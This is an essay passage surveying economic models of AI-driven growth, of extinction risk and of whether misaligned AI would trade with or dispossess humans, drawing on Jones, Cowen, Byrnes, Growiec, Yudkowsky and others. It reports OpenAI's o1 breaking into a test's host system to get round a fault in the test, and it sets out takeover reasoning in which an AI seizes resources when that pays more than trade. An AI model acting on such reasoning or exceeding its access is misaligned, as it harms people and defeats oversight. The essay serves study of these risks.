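| All cognitive work | One third | 14% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of everything | 50% | 26% | 100% | 700% |

Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would make Americans only about 2% richer if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, unlimited cognitive work of every kind would raise GDP by less than a fifth. But the table shows that the gain depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.75, the same work would more than triple GDP, and at 1 the gain would have no limit.

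Economists call tasks that hold back the rest *weak links*. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times as productive. Computers can invert matrices very quickly, but deciding which matrix to invert is a weak link because people still have to do it.

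Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model with some seventy years of US data. They found that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks to machines, which improve faster. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. For one step in this calculation, which they call "heroic", they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research how many tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate was half of what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and human improvement across private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

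They then run the model forwards, with automation and research speeding each other up. If machines keep improving as fast as they have across private business, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and the average person in 2060 is 13% richer than on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that version, incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

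In the slower version, Jones and Tonetti compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which humans always do 3% of them. Growth explodes in the first and falls towards half a per cent a year in the second. But for the next 75 years, people could not tell from the growth figures which future they were in.

Total growth may also stay modest for years even if AI advances rapidly and causes major changes, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on Conversable Economist, the blog of the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*.

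### When growth explodes

Industrialised countries have had fairly stable growth for a long time. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) surveys ways AI could end that stability. The main one is by removing the limit that the supply of workers places on growth. Companies can buy more machines but cannot manufacture more people, so each extra machine is worth less than the last without more people to work alongside it. If AI could do all the work, companies could build workers too, and this limit would disappear.

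Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that the economy invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year, and that each dollar of capital initially supports 40 cents of annual output. If capital could produce everything without human labor, it would grow by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If better technology doubled what each dollar of capital produced, growth would rise to 11%. A second doubling would raise it to 27%, and AI systems doing research would keep working on further doublings.

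Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in 2023, before they co-founded Mechanize. Their paper, *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reports that growth models consistently predict explosive growth, perhaps ten times today's rate, if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They think this is about as likely as not by the end of the century, provided that AI does automate nearly everything. They accept that a low elasticity could prevent it, but they doubt that regulation would hold it back for long, because governments would have to keep the rules in place almost everywhere while giving up potentially enormous gains.

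More recent models fall between these positions. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), automating one task produces data that helps to automate others, and growth eventually explodes. Automation can start quickly but takes a long time to reach almost every task, and a small core of fully automated industries can grow rapidly while the rest of the economy lags behind. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth runs away despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, includes bottlenecks but represents the fit between human and AI work by a single fixed number. Its first release leaves out rules that might reserve some work, such as that of lawyers and judges, for people.

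The models' headline figures differ, but in all of them growth explodes if machines can do everything and stays limited if an essential part of the work remains human. The forecasts therefore depend mostly on how long that part lasts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks Jones and Tonetti make it last too long. In their model, new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them up, because that would be most profitable. The model also does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it cannot represent recursive self-improvement, and it has no digital workers that companies can add by the million. But Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

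In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones about timing. Bayesian Investor puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

### Cowen's slow take-off

Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point to annual growth, an estimate he calls "very much a guess". He gave his reasons in February 2025 in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025). He is about as optimistic about the technology itself as the people he talks to who work on it, so his reasons do not come from pessimism about AI models. He also doubts that standard growth models will give reliable answers. He writes that it is as if "some Star Trek technology fell into our backyard", and the open question for him is how long people will take to fit it in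 with everything else they do.

Cowen's first reason is *cost disease*. Sectors that become more productive get cheaper, so as AI improves, the slow sectors will make up a growing share of the economy. Much of GDP already comes from government and from industries that depend on government money, and he does not expect these to use AI well any time soon.

Cowen's next reason is that humans become the bottleneck. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new medicines will depend on how fast the Food and Drug Administration can approve them. In some kinds of teamwork the worst performer sets the standard for everyone, and Cowen expects that in many offices the worst performer will soon be the human. A worker who cannot tell that a new model is cleverer than the last one will waste most of the improvement. He later told *The Economist* that the stronger AI becomes,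 "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

Cowen also argues from history. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, though he expects AI to spread faster. American growth has stayed close to 2% a year through wars, depressions and many new technologies. Cowen admits that he can't fully explain this, but he thinks nobody should be confident in a forecast far from 2% until they can explain it.

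Cowen's extra half a percentage point of growth a year would, after thirty years, make the economy about 16% larger than it would otherwise have been. That does not sound like the "very different" world he expects in a few decades. He may mean that life will change more than GDP does, as it did with earlier technologies. If so, his growth forecast is a poor guide to how much AI will change anything else, including who holds power.

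Cowen's other evidence was that market prices did not point to a rapid transformation. But share prices are hard to interpret as forecasts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that AGI could raise both the profits investors expect and the interest rates they use to discount them, so much of the effect on prices might cancel out.

### The American economy in late 2026

US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2½% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026), a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which the data-centre boom had not happened. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

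The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. Spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports, which do not count towards GDP, made up about one percentage point of that. The stock market boom also raised GDP, because people who feel richer spend more, and including it brings the total to about 0.6%. Furman cautions in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses to any change, partly because economists estimated much of it using data from calm periods.

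These estimates count the effect of building AI and leave out any benefit from using it. Furman thinks AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% over the previous business cycle. Both recent figures are close to the average since 1947, which is 2.2%.

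Little of the recent improvement appears to come from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, conclude that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. Some of AI's benefit may be missing from the statistics, as the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains. If a worker writes a better report in less time and the client pays the same price, national accounts can miss the gain.

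So far, the people who expected modest growth have been right. METR's estimate that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace does not contradict this, because a few thousand people at an AI company can work much faster without visibly affecting an economy of 340 million people.

### Losing control before the boom

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, warned against relying on growth figures in "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds" (2020). He argued that the date to worry about is the *point of no return*, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a catastrophe, and that it could come before growth speeds up. At the time, some researchers defined a slow AI take-off as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Such a take-off sounds safe because people would have years of extraordinary growth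 as a warning, but on Kokotajlo's argument that warning could come too late.

An AI that was exceptionally good at hacking, persuasion or AI research might bring the world to that point from inside one company, without first building anything that shows up in GDP. The Spanish overthrew the Aztec empire in about two years, when the world economy was hardly growing and with no boom in the Aztec economy beforehand.

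Jones, one of the economists who expect weak links to delay the boom, agrees with part of this. He writes that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks". A chain fails if any one link breaks. In his model, an AI that is superhuman at software engineering might add only 2% to GDP, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Elsewhere he has modelled how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster growth. He evidently does not take a modest growth forecast as proof that AI is safe.

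Jones's examples involve people misusing AI. Weak links offer more protection against an AI that wants to get rid of people, because it would need electricity, chips and repairs. If humans still do essential work in power stations and factories, killing them would also shut down the machines the AI needs. An economy in which robots had taken over that work would presumably have grown a great deal. This is the best reason to think that growth is related to danger. But an AI that seized power could keep people working, as human conquerors usually have, and build the robots afterwards. Slow growth is therefore some evidence that AI could not yet manage without people, but little evidence about whether it could take control of them.

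GDP could even fall while AI was advancing. *AI could cause a drop in GDP even if markets are competitive* sets out a simple model in which automation lowers wages, people respond by working less, and total production drops until AI has replaced human labour completely. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas examined several models of this kind and found that growth would turn negative only under conditions that are probably too extreme to occur. But he distinguishes negative growth from merely disappointing growth, which needs less extreme assumptions and would still hide AI's progress.

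### Byrnes's four complaints

Kokotajlo objects to one statistic, while Byrnes objects to much of economists' training. The AGI Byrnes has in mind could found a company and run it for years, using remotely operated robots for physical work. He agrees that the language models available when he wrote in 2025 would have done this badly.

Byrnes first objects to the words "labour" and "capital". Because AGI isn't human, economists class it as capital, like injection-moulding machines. Capital sits idle until somebody uses it, and firms take years to learn how. But a skilled and enterprising immigrant can be useful soon after arriving, without waiting for the economy to reorganise around her, and Byrnes expects the same of AGI. If he is right, electricity, which took forty years to spread, may be the wrong comparison.

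The second is about *equilibrium*, the point where supply and demand balance. Economists have found that a larger population does not drive wages down permanently, because there is always more work worth doing, and that products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience making them. Both would apply to AGI. Making more of it would lower its cost without using up the valuable work, so making still more would be profitable, and Byrnes concludes that the price would never settle. His precedent is humans, who went from a few thousand individuals to eight billion with an economy of $80 trillion. People take two decades to raise, but a cyanobacterium, which he describes as a factory that builds copies of itself from common materials and sunlight, can double in a day.

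Byrnes's third complaint is that economists use GDP growth as a stand-in for change in general. A cheap new technology might transform the world while adding little to GDP if regulation kept everything else slow and expensive. He is willing to argue about GDP, but he doesn't think that argument should decide whether AGI will be a big deal.

The last complaint, which Byrnes considers the most important, is that economists study trade and forget that a strong enough party can sometimes do better by killing people and taking their property. People who have watched films about robots or read about colonialism ask what the newcomers will want and who will have the weapons, but Byrnes thinks economics courses teach them to stop asking.

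Economists' standard answer to stories about runaway loops is that prices slow them down. When the supply of something rises, its price falls, and producers have less reason to make more. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, uses the same principle to answer a different scenario, in which AI causes a spiral of layoffs.

Readers of Byrnes's post, some of them economists, made a more careful version of the point. A market is in equilibrium when buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell at the current price, and this can be true at every moment even if price and quantity keep changing. Economists use these *dynamic equilibria* to study growth. A shortage of electricity or chips could also make each additional AI more expensive than the last. Byrnes answered that people or AIs would redesign products to avoid the scarce parts, and pointed out that the human brain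 runs on sugar, water and oxygen. He accepted that growth would not be infinite.

His critics have the stronger argument on this complaint. A price can balance a market every day while the number of AIs doubles every month, so equilibrium does not rule out the explosion he fears. Economists themselves have built explosive-growth models of the kind Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed.

Critics also pointed out that Cowen, whom Byrnes criticises, does not treat AI as ordinary capital. Cowen says it is partly more labour, partly more capital and partly higher productivity, and that none of the three describes it well. The critics think economists leave out AIs that start companies or stage coups mainly because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to do such things, not because they call it "capital". They added that if AGI transformed many industries, the change would show up in GDP. That is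 probably true, but Kokotajlo is concerned with what happens before then.

Byrnes largely accepted this account of the disagreement. He objects to people who have never considered AGI as a possibility, not to an economist who says it would have extreme consequences but is unlikely to arrive soon. He does not think a long wait would excuse ignoring the possibility, since governments already plan for the climate of 2100.

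A low growth forecast is therefore weak evidence that AI will be safe, because the forecaster has usually assumed that humans will keep doing some essential work. That assumption needs to be supported by evidence about AI, not by the forecast that depends on it.

### Hardware, software and the last weak link

Jakub Growiec, an economics professor who describes himself as a doomer, would replace the division between labour and capital with one between *hardware*, which does physical work, and *software*, which processes information. Hardware includes muscles and tractors, while software includes brains and computer programs. This puts AI in the same category as the human brain, which it can replace, whereas economists who use the old categories group it with tractors. Production still needs both hardware and software. If thinking became cheap and abundant, the economy would be short of machines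 to act on it, so growth would depend on how quickly anyone could build robots and factories.

He has found few places to publish such ideas. Responding to *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a critique of the standard assumptions, he says that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups and that small changes to established models are much easier to publish. An outsider reading the journals may therefore overestimate how much economists who have thought about AGI agree on modest growth.

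The explosive-growth models require every task to be automated, and Growiec also points out that this includes managing companies, setting strategy and making political decisions. If a company automates everything except its chief executive, the chief executive becomes the bottleneck, and a competitor that automates that job too may drive the company out of business. Jones and Tonetti find that growth explodes only when the last weak links are gone. Some of those links are the people in charge, so they would have handed over their jobs before the explosion appeared in the GDP figures.

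## How do economists weigh faster growth against extinction?

However much AI adds to growth, people still have to decide how much danger to accept in return. Charles Jones, who expects weak links to delay the boom, models that choice formally in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He supposes that AI makes everyone much richer but might kill everyone, and calculates how long society should keep using it. He calls the yearly chances of extinction in his examples "completely made up" and uses them to find out what the decision depends on.

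### Forty years of AI, or none

Suppose society runs AI for *T* years. Each year, consumption grows at rate *g* and everyone dies with probability *d*, so the chance of surviving to the end is e^(−*dT*). For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that the survivors then consume at the new level forever.

The model also needs a value for being alive. Policymakers typically value the life of a 40-year-old American at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each remaining year, which is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Jones therefore sets the value of a year of life today, *u*, at 6, and the value of being dead at zero. He first assumes *logarithmic utility*, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. On that assumption, *T* years of growth raise the value of life from *u* to *u* + *gT*, and expected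 welfare is

*W* = e^(−*dT*) × (*u* + *gT*)

One more year of AI adds *g* to the value of life but carries a chance *d* of losing all of it. Society should stop when the gain equals the expected loss:

*g* = *d* × (*u* + *gT*), so *T* = 1/*d* − *u*/*g*

With a 1% yearly chance of extinction and 10% growth, *T* is 100 − 60, or 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is 33%. By comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the formula gives minus ten years, which means that society should never start.

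The 40-year gamble would raise expected welfare by only 12%, from 6 to 6.7. The value of life would rise from 6 to 10 if humanity survived, but the chance of extinction is one in three.

The answer is also very sensitive to *d*. The break-even point is *g*/*u*, or about 1.7% a year. A planner who is sure the danger is 1% runs AI for 40 years, and one who is sure it is 2% does not run it at all. One who thinks the two equally likely runs it for about seven and a half years. Nobody can come close to measuring the danger precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

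Much also depends on *relative risk aversion*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. It equals 1 with logarithmic utility. At 2, utility has a ceiling: in Jones's units, welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. Life is worth 6 now and could never be worth more than 7, so people have little left to gamble for. Running the same calculation with a 1% yearly danger, society should stop when

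*c* = (*g* + *d*) / 7*d* = 0.11 / 0.07 = 1.57

Consumption reaches that level after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction along the way. At a risk aversion of 3, the best choice is to run AI for 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction. The break-even point stays at 1.7% because every version starts from the same value of life, so risk aversion changes how long society should run AI but not whether it should start.

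People would disagree about this gamble even if they agreed about the odds. In the model, rich people value a year of life more, relative to consumption, than poor people do, so poor people have more reason to take the risk.

### When AI also lengthens lives

In Jones's other model, AI risks causing extinction only once, when it is adopted. The model compares a world that adopts AI with one that keeps growing at 2% a year, and the table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" is an extreme case in which AI removes all limits on wealth at once. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

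| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If utility has a ceiling, how fast AI makes the economy grow has rather little effect on how much extinction risk is acceptable. At a risk aversion of 2, going from 10% growth to unlimited wealth raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

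Longer lives make a much bigger difference because they are not limited by the ceiling. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for a person's ordinary chance of dying. Halving the death rate cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of future welfare worth a third more. A planner would accept up to a 25% chance of extinction for that gain, before counting any extra wealth.

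This result depends on treating human extinction as equivalent to the deaths of the same number of individuals. For Jones's planner, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones concedes that many people would reject this and might set stricter limits. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give an economic reason to reject it. Parents can hedge against individual deaths by having more children, but they can't hedge against extinction this way. Growiec and Prettner also find that expecting extinction makes people discount the future more heavily, so a greater danger gives them less reason to invest in preventing it.

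Caring more about future generations makes Jones's planner more cautious if AI only brings wealth, but can make the planner less cautious if AI also halves the death rate. Future people would then live longer too, and with a low enough discount rate the acceptable chance of extinction rises above 90%. Jones explains this with a world in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans eventually doubles the population, and a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would accept a 50% chance of extinction in exchange.

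### What safety is worth

In both models the danger is fixed, and society can only accept it or do without AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build AI anyway and asks how much money should go into making it safer. He starts with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

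The right amount to spend then depends on how much it reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, the chance of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP on it would eliminate a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only the welfare of people already alive. Adding one future generation the size of the present one raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP a year.

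Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, drawing the chance of extinction from a range of 0% to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, and zero in 33%, because the danger was very small or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% is not the probability that heavy spending is right.

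In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compares these sums with the 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP that the United States spends on limiting climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the catastrophes more concrete. He also thinks it is less clear what the spending would achieve than it was with Covid. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, so their cost includes lost growth.

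The effectiveness of safety research is the main unknown in a newer model by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control. It considers a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI by no more than a year so that a rival does not catch up. In Gan's example, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows if nobody did any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing power, so the research would take about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months in total. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the example assumes.

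Nobody has measured that productivity. Gan chose its value, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, to match the AI Futures Project's judgements. The calculation does show why a pause alone may not help much. The models already in use remain dangerous during the pause, and the extra time is valuable only if researchers use it to learn something.

### After a takeover

Jones treats the danger as a single number, whereas Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide it into four steps. AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task has to arrive (*p*₁) and take over the important decisions (*p*₂). Its goals may then be misaligned from the start (*p*₃). If they are not, it may still be impossible to correct when its goals drift or circumstances change (*p*₄). The probability of doom is

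*p*₁ × *p*₂ × (*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄)

If every step has a probability of one half, the result is 19%. Growiec and Prettner's definition of a takeover includes people voluntarily handing over decisions because their competitors are doing so. They expect no growth explosion without a takeover.

They describe five ways it could go wrong. The AI might not care about people at all. It might pursue a version of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or one that includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. Rapid growth might have side effects that build up until they kill everyone. Or the AI might stop working after people have forgotten how to manage without it.

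In the main scenario, AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year and relative risk aversion is 1.5. A planner who discounts the future by 3% a year would accept at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction in exchange for this growth. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction.

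The 0.28% figure is much lower than anything in Jones's table, largely because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set welfare at zero for someone at bare subsistence, and their results imply that average consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. This puts people at 99.5% of the highest welfare that any amount of money could bring, and makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses six, based on the values policymakers use. If Growiec and Prettner used six and left the rest of their main scenario unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16%, and a planner who put the danger at 10% would go ahead.

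Their choice of risk aversion is also disputable. They say most estimates are above 1, but Lashkari cites studies of how much more people pay for safety as they get richer, which imply a value between 0.3 and 0.8. In that range, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction, there is never a reason to switch AI off in Jones's first model, even though extinction eventually becomes almost certain.

Growiec and Prettner's case for spending on safety is more robust. Even with logarithmic utility, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In an economy growing at 30% a year, this means reaching each level of consumption about seven years late, so it is less absurd than it sounds. With Jones's value of life, people should still be willing to give up about 80%.

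### Where the probability comes from

These models are not evidence that the danger is absent. If *d* were zero, there would be no dilemma, and society should run AI for as long as it likes. Jones takes the danger seriously. In *Chad Jones* (2025), a talk transcript from the San Francisco Fed, he calls himself an optimist by nature but says that things need not end well for humans even if AI is "incredible".

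Lashkari defends the exercise by arguing that a lack of data is no reason to abandon an important problem. Companies and governments are already choosing how fast to build AI, with or without a model. A model at least shows which beliefs they should argue about. In Jones's work, the conclusions depend heavily on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 2%, whether AI will extend lives and whether safety research works.

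But those beliefs have to come from outside the models. For the size of the danger, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5% or 10% depending on the question. Lashkari quotes Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, who objects that many of the survey's questions are written from the "AI-doomer" point of view. Lashkari also considers planning for the highest probability that one cannot rule out. Under that rule, anyone in Jones's first model who could not rule out 2% would refuse to start.

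The models also don't include a mechanism by which people would lose control. *d* doesn't depend on what an AI wants, what it can do or how well people defend themselves, so these aren't the kind of formal models of catastrophe that Cowen asks for. Jones's first model even assumes that people keep control, since they can choose to run AI for 40 years only if someone can turn it off after that. Growiec and Prettner do include a takeover, but they chose its probability themselves for illustration.

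They also measure welfare only by consumption and survival. In their model's best outcome, everyone is rich and a benevolent AI has permanently taken over the important decisions. That outcome would be a catastrophe by the standards of anyone who thinks a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future is catastrophic.

All these calculations concern a planner who acts for everyone, but rival companies and governments make the real decisions. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes most of the prize and everyone shares the catastrophe. Under some conditions, which the paper calls the "suicide region", competitors deploy AI early even though doing so has negative expected value. Greater danger does not deter them, and it widens the gap between what they do and what would be best for society. Growiec and Prettner add that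 the few people likely to make the decision, such as political leaders and the heads of AI companies, seem unusually willing to take existential risks.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) points out that Jones's work also "takes for granted that misaligned ASI [artificial superintelligence] will harm humans". If a misaligned ASI had good reason to leave people alone, *d* could be low even if misalignment were likely.

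## Would powerful AIs trade with people or take what they have?

A misaligned AI would have a good reason not to attack people if it gained more by trading with them. Trade seems to have reduced conflict among humans. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 1999 review that counted about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, letting Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian shares made them more likely to vote in favour of peace.

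In all these cases, each side had something the other wanted. David Ricardo's writing on foreign trade two centuries ago gave economists an answer to the worry that an AI able to do every job better than any person might have no use for people.

### Hiring someone who is worse at everything

Suppose an AI and a technician called Ana can each spend the day writing reports or repairing servers.

| | Reports in a day | Repairs in a day | Reports given up for each repair |
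|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is a hundred times better than Ana at reports and ten times better at repairs. But in the time it takes to do one repair, it could write ten reports. If it gives Ana five reports to do the repair instead, it comes out five ahead, and she ends the day with five reports when she could have written only one. Both gain from trading a repair for any number of reports between one and ten. Ana has the comparative advantage in repairs because she gives up fewer reports to do one.

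If the AI became ten times better at writing reports and no better at repairs, it could write a hundred reports in the time it took to do one repair, so Ana could charge far more for repairs. Salib and Goldstein therefore think a more capable AI may have more reason to hire people. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have something better to do than maintain its own machines, and it might give people vaccine formulas in exchange for maintaining them.

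Unlike Ana, an AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or electricity than of time. Salib and Goldstein accept that it matters which of the two is scarce. People can live without chips, so an AI short of chips has reason to hire them. But people need energy to live, and an AI short of energy would do better to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a very powerful AI might build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage.

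### A gain from trade is not a living

Suppose Ana needs one plot of land for food and housing, and the same plot covered in solar panels would power enough AI to write 50 reports a day. A landlord who can get 50 reports a day from the AI will not rent to Ana for less. But she can't earn more than ten a day, because above that price the AI would do the repair itself. She therefore cannot pay the rent, even though trade has raised her income as much as tenfold.

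The figure of 50 is illustrative, but land could be worth much more to AIs than to farmers. Solar panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight that reaches them into electricity, while crops usually store 1% or less of it.

Yudkowsky made the same objection in 2024, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and even the less productive country gains from trade. He points out that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work did not always cover the price of their hay, and owners sent them to the glue factory. European settlers also did not always stand to gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land.

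Ana would be much better off if she owned land. She could live on one plot rent-free and let a second for 50 reports a day, five times the most she could earn by working. Hanson's hopes for humanity depend on this kind of income. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he concedes that if AI took over the economy suddenly, most people would no longer be able to earn a living and might starve without charity. Few of them own AIs, or the hardware, energy, patents and land that AIs need. He suggests insurance that pays out from a worldwide portfolio of such assets if AI suddenly takes most jobs.

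### When taking pays more

Owning the plot also makes Ana worth robbing. An AI that took the land she lives on would gain 50 reports a day and lose the five it makes on her repair. Taking it would pay unless the conflict cost the AI the equivalent of more than 45 reports a day. More generally, an AI that cares only about its own goals will prefer to take what people have when

*R* − *C* > *G*

where *R* is the value of the resources it would gain, *C* is the expected cost of the conflict, including the chance of losing, and *G* is what it would have gained by continuing to trade. Comparative advantage is a reason to expect *G* to be above zero. It has no bearing on *R* or *C*, the terms that Byrnes accuses economists of forgetting.

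Even enemies can have reason to keep the peace if a war would destroy some of what they want. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which humans and AIs are equally strong and a war would destroy 20% of everything. Each side can expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. If the AIs had a 90% chance of winning, they could expect 72% and people 8%. Both sides could still do better by splitting the 20% that a war would destroy, but people might have to accept little more than 8%. If the AIs were certain to win without destroying anything, they would have no reason to bargain.

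Some optimists think *R* would be too small for a superintelligence to bother with, because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar panels could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. You couldn't get it by selling him a biscuit either if he can buy one for less elsewhere, so he would have to want you to have the money.

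An AI with modest ambitions might not want all the sunlight, but Yudkowsky doubts that companies would settle for one. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, the company would call it a failure and build another. He thinks training AI to solve hard problems also trains it not to give up. In one security test, OpenAI's o1 model had to break into some software and retrieve a secret, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model found a way into the system that ran the test and started a new copy of the software with an instruction to print the secret.

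The Arnault comparison shows that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. But when so few resources are involved, even a minor consideration, such as a slight interest in people's survival or a tiny risk in attacking them, could be enough reason to spare them. All human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that wanted people alive could easily keep them alive, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make an AI want that.

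The comparison also describes a late stage, when an AI could build things around the Sun. Long before then, it would depend on power stations, mines and chip factories on Earth, and people own nearly all of them. At that earlier stage, *R* would be most of what the AI could get.

### A market with one extra option

Cowen complained on the podcast EconTalk that after some twenty years of serious discussion, nobody had produced a formal model of existential risk from AI. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* offers one by adding one option to a textbook market.

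In the textbook version, *n* consumers trade *m* goods. Each consumer starts with some of every good and always prefers to have more. Consumer *i* starts with *e*ᵢⱼ of good *j* and, at prices *p*ⱼ, chooses the amounts *x*ᵢⱼ that bring the most satisfaction, subject to a budget:

∑ⱼ *p*ⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ ∑ⱼ *p*ⱼ*e*ᵢⱼ

The market is in equilibrium when the amounts of each good that consumers choose add up to the amount that exists. Now suppose consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI. Before trading starts, it chooses either to trade as usual (*k* = 0) or to kill everyone else and take their goods (*k* = 1).

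The theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everyone, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof relies on the total amount of each good being fixed. If the AI kills everyone, it has the entire supply, and there are always prices at which it is content to keep exactly that. If it trades instead, it must end up with less, because the other consumers start with something and will keep or buy something.

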